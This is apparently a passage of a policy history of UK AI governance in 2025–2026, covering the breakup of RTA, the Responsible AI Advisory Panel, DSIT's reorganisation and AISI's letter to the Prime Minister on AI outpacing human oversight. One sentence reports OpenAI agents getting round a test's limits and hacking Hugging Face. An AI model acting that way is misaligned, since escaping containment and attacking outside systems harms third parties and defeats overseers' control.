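In January 2025 the government merged the existing Government Digital Service (GDS), CDDO and its in-house AI development team into an enlarged GDS within DSIT. On 22 January, RTA's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), announced that DSIT was dividing the unit's work between three teams. The staff who worked with the public sector on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies moved to GDS, alongside CDDO's data ethics team. The new AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, an annual £1 million award for AI projects that benefit the public. The staff who studied public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team. The post also said that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

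RTA explained that the split would put specialists "close to work to drive adoption". Lawrence had made a good argument for this to the Lords in 2023, which was that a central group struggles to spread its expertise. The move made obvious sense for the ATRS, which RTA and CDDO had been running together from different departments. But the people promoting AI assurance now worked in a unit named after AI's opportunities, and DSIT no longer had one team looking at the ethics of data and AI across both government and business.

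Ministerial answers have since given two different accounts of where the work went. On 20 October 2025, Murray told Parliament that RTA's "key areas" were now embedded across DSIT, "including in the newly expanded Government Digital Service" (GDS). The next day, in reply to a question about staff numbers, he wrote that there was "no direct equivalence" between RTA's functions and those of GDS, and that DSIT had disbanded the unit and moved its functions into "other DSIT policy teams".

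The first answer is more reliable because it agrees with RTA's last post, and the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* states that the teams behind the standard are now in GDS. The second may be true in a narrow sense, because no single team in GDS does everything that RTA did. But the MP had asked how many people in GDS, and how many elsewhere in DSIT, were now doing equivalent work. Murray gave neither number, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 33 staff posts of March 2024 still exist.

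## A new advisory panel and the break-up of the department, 2025 to 2026

On 2 March 2026, nearly 30 months after the CDEI board closed, the government again had a standing panel of outside advisers on its use of AI. Four months later, a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department the panel had been set up to advise. The same reorganisation brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister, and by the end of November he had read its advice aloud to MPs.

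### From announcement to first meeting

In January 2025, the month DSIT split up RTA, the government promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel in its *Blueprint for modern digital government*. The panel was to include people from industry, universities, civil society and the public sector, "including frontline workers", and to offer "constructive challenge".

On 16 July 2025, DSIT invited experts to apply for an advisory panel of eight to twelve external members, which would meet quarterly for a year (DSIT, 2025). The Government Digital Service's *Role specification for external panel members* required expertise in at least one of five areas, including data and AI ethics, technology regulation and the effects of AI on workers. Applications closed on 18 August, but the panel did not meet for another six months. By then Ian Murray had replaced Feryal Clark, the minister originally due to attend.

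Anyone could apply, as with the CDEI board, but CDEI's members held paid public appointments. The panel's terms of reference, in the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), describe it as "an informal stakeholder group" whose members attend by invitation and without pay. Neither the terms nor the role specification explains who would choose among the applicants. Members must pass security checks and follow the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, but the terms do not provide for a public register of interests like the one CDEI kept.

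GDS expects each member to give one to two hours a month, or at most 24 hours in the panel's first year. That is very little time for a remit covering all development and use of AI across the UK government.

### Who sits on it

The chair is Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data and used to lead the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes trustworthy use of data. Her appointment suggests that GDS was not looking for an easy ride, since her colleague Gavin Freeguard had publicly called the ATRS insufficient to earn trust. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other members, more than DSIT had planned:

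- Universities: Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, and Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, who also heads the research programme Responsible AI UK.
- Business: Alice Genevois, who has led work on responsible AI at Lloyds Banking Group; Justine Roberts, founder of the parenting forum Mumsnet; and two specialists in helping organisations adopt AI, Antonio Weiss of the consultancy The PSC and Andrea Jones of VisVira.
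- Former officials and regulators: Laura Gilbert, who led the government's in-house AI team and is now at the Tony Blair Institute; Gill Whitehead, who led online safety work at the regulator Ofcom; and Felicity Oswald, who worked at the National Cyber Security Centre and now runs Girlguiding. (Marion Oswald, of the CDEI board, is a different person.)
- Workers and councils: Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress, and the Local Government Association, which Annie Radcliffe represents.
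- Skills, inclusion and young people: Mark Smith, who runs a college for digital skills; Ashleigh Ainsley, co-founder of the diversity organisation Colorintech; and Hamza Sohaib, who sits on the Home Office's Youth Board.

None of these people is listed as a serving civil servant, whereas three of the seven advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce were officials. Nobody on the list works for a company that builds frontier models. Despite the promise in the *Blueprint*, the list has no frontline public-sector worker unless the union and council representatives count. Weiss and Jones do work that could overlap with the panel's subject, which makes the lack of a provision for a public register more of a problem.

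Lawrence, the last chair of CDEI's board, is the only one of its eight final members to sit on the panel. He brings some experience of the earlier board, but the panel is a different body with a narrower remit. It deals only with AI in government, while the board's remit also covered private uses of AI, such as hiring tools.

### What the panel has done

Tennison described the panel's first months in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), a blog post of 18 June. She thought that it could usefully give three kinds of advice:

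- Advice to teams building particular AI products and services.
- Advice to DSIT ministers on wider questions, such as how to be open with the public about AI, and how to buy it without losing public trust or becoming too dependent on foreign technology.
- Advice to the AI team in GDS on getting more of the public sector to adopt responsible practices.

The first kind had gone furthest. Two subgroups of members worked with the team behind Gov Voice, a programme to develop shared AI voice technology for government call centres. They reported back at the panel's second meeting on 3 June. The Government Digital Service's summary of that meeting, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026), records that members stressed that government should measure public trust and results for users as well as efficiency. This matters for a call centre, where a system can shorten calls without solving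 callers' problems.

The panel also began to look at AI tutoring, a programme to give school pupils personalised help and narrow the attainment gap between them. Officials presented the project and the published safety standards for generative AI in education, which cover children's emotional and social development as well as their learning. Members discussed child safety, accessibility, parental oversight and the need for strong evidence before the government expands such tools.

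Both projects were still in development, when advice is easiest to follow. The panel can examine a government project in detail as long as the material is classified no higher than "Official-Sensitive", which covers most routine government business. The minister can also ask a team to bring its project to the panel. But under the panel's terms, review is not a standard requirement, so a department may never have to show the panel a troublesome project.

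The most specific early finding was about testing large language models. Developers often try to make a chatbot more accurate by having it retrieve official documents and use them when it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Tennison reported that the answers were still hard to evaluate. To measure how often a chatbot is right about, say, a benefit claim, testers need a collection of real questions with known good answers, which many public bodies don't have.

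Tennison argued that a company might get by with a warning that its chatbot can make mistakes, though she doubted even that. In public services, a wrong answer can harm the person who follows it and weaken trust in the service. She gave no figures and did not name the projects, so this is an informed observation by outsiders, not a measured result. Departments could still act on it by building these collections before they buy a chatbot.

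Tennison wrote that the panel was "operating as a pilot", partly to find out what help an outside panel could give. She wrote that it was not a governance body and could not provide assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. Its members did not have deep expertise in every relevant subject and could not speak for all the communities that AI in public services affects. Ministers can reject the panel's advice, and the terms do not oblige them to reply to it. The same was true of the CDEI board's advice.

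### What the minutes disclose

The Government Digital Service (GDS) promised only "a short summary report" of each full meeting. It published the first, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026), on 1 May, two months after the meeting. The minutes record that Murray spoke about the potential of AI and the need to keep public confidence, the government's Chief AI Officer, Kalbir Sohi, gave an overview of current projects, and members began to choose priorities. They do not list the attendees or the priorities.

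The June summary came out within two weeks and is more informative, but it mostly lists the topics that members "discussed", "explored" or "considered". Members spent a good deal of time on the ATRS, for example, but the summary does not record whether they thought it was working. They also identified gaps in the government's guidance on responsible AI, including the experience of workers and citizens and the wider public sector's capacity to apply the guidance.

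CDEI's minutes were also short summaries, but they recorded disagreement, such as the board's objection to the government's use of "AI safety". Two meetings, the first mainly an introduction, are too few to show that the new panel avoids such arguments, but the public cannot yet see whether its members have objected to anything.

The panel is due to produce a written report, which Tennison called "a final independent report", at the end of its first year, around March 2027. The CDEI board was not required to produce one, and the report could be more revealing than the summaries. It is unclear whether the panel has met since June 2026, although its terms require at least one full meeting a quarter.

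### The break-up of DSIT

Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and redistributed DSIT's functions that month. GDS went to the culture department. AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the work of other departments. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend Cabinet. By September he held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Commons science committee's letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

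The government also set up the 2026 AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, who had been its Chief Scientific Adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cabinet Office's 24 July press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented this as the first time that AI would be "at the very centre of government". That is an exaggeration, because the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce had reported directly to the Prime Minister in 2023. Unlike the new taskforce, however, the earlier one was part of an ordinary department, DSIT.

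The reorganisation left the Responsible AI Advisory Panel with terms that no longer matched the structure of government. The panel belongs to GDS, which is now in the culture department, but the Cabinet Office is responsible for getting the public sector to use AI. The terms were written for a single department, DSIT, that had both GDS and this responsibility. They require the panel to advise DSIT's ministers and to send its final report to DSIT's minister for AI and digital government, who was also to receive a recommendation on whether the panel should continue after its first year.

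The government could fix this by naming a new minister and revising a few lines of the terms. It may have done so privately, but there is no clear public account of who now receives the panel's advice. The uncertainty matters more for this panel than for a statutory body, because an informal group on a one-year trial can end without anyone deciding to close it, much as the CDEI board did.

### AISI and access to models

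AISI, by contrast, gained a more direct route to the Prime Minister. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would be both AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce. She had previously been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The two new roles should help AISI's findings reach decision-makers quickly, but they also make it harder for outsiders to distinguish AISI's advice from the government's own position.

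During 2026 the White House had companies hold back new models from AISI, reportedly for 17 days, despite AISI's closeness to the Prime Minister. AISI could do little about it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share the models it tests and relies on the companies' goodwill.

The 2026 dispute showed that AISI also depended on the US government, which can put pressure on the companies in ways the UK cannot. Testing a model before release is meant to find problems while the company can still fix them, so even a seventeen-day interruption could use up all the time available.

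Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting skilled staff for less than private-sector pay, but think it now has to show its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies. Taylor (2026) made a similar assessment in October in *The UK's AI Security Institute*. She thought AISI kept the UK in touch with AI development in the US and China, but was on "a delicate path" as more people called for regulation.

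In July, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and whether the government was considering legal requirements instead. Such requirements could give AISI, or a regulator working with it, a right to the access that AISI currently has to request.

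### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were very unsure how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

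According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always behaves as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They concluded that if development continued as it was, AI might improve faster than the means of supervising and controlling it, though they again called this highly uncertain.

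Some of the evidence in the letter came from the companies, including OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. AISI has better access to these companies than any outside board ever had, but it still relied partly on what they chose to disclose about how they use AI internally.

Burnham used the letter the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He read out two passages and said he would publish the whole letter that afternoon. A transcript by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he then set out four principles:

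- Humans should be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham wanted other countries to adopt these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) added that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted an independent evaluation of their models.

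Burnham's summary of the advice was slightly stronger than the advice itself. In Byrne's transcript, he finishes reading a passage in which the directors emphasised how uncertain they were, then says in his own words that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes that statement to the letter instead.

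The letter alone does not explain the policy. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He told the committee that his intervention came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as from AISI. Liam Byrne, who was questioning him, thought the principles echoed a report on AI safety that he and other MPs had published two weeks earlier.

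Still, AISI's advice was clearly influential. The Prime Minister quoted it to Parliament the day after it was dated, which happens to few bodies, and no recommendation of the CDEI board is known to have had a comparable effect. The directors also put their doubts about current safety techniques in writing, an uncomfortable message for a government that wants more use of AI.

But the public saw the letter because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, on the day he made an announcement that the letter supported. CDEI published its board's minutes, sometimes late, whether or not they suited ministers. A letter from AISI criticising the Prime Minister's policy would have no such guarantee of publication.

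Burnham's third principle would require more than AISI can currently do. Byrne asked him whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people in the companies were worried and had told him that governments needed to intervene. He was offering the companies AISI's help with independent checks, which they could decline.
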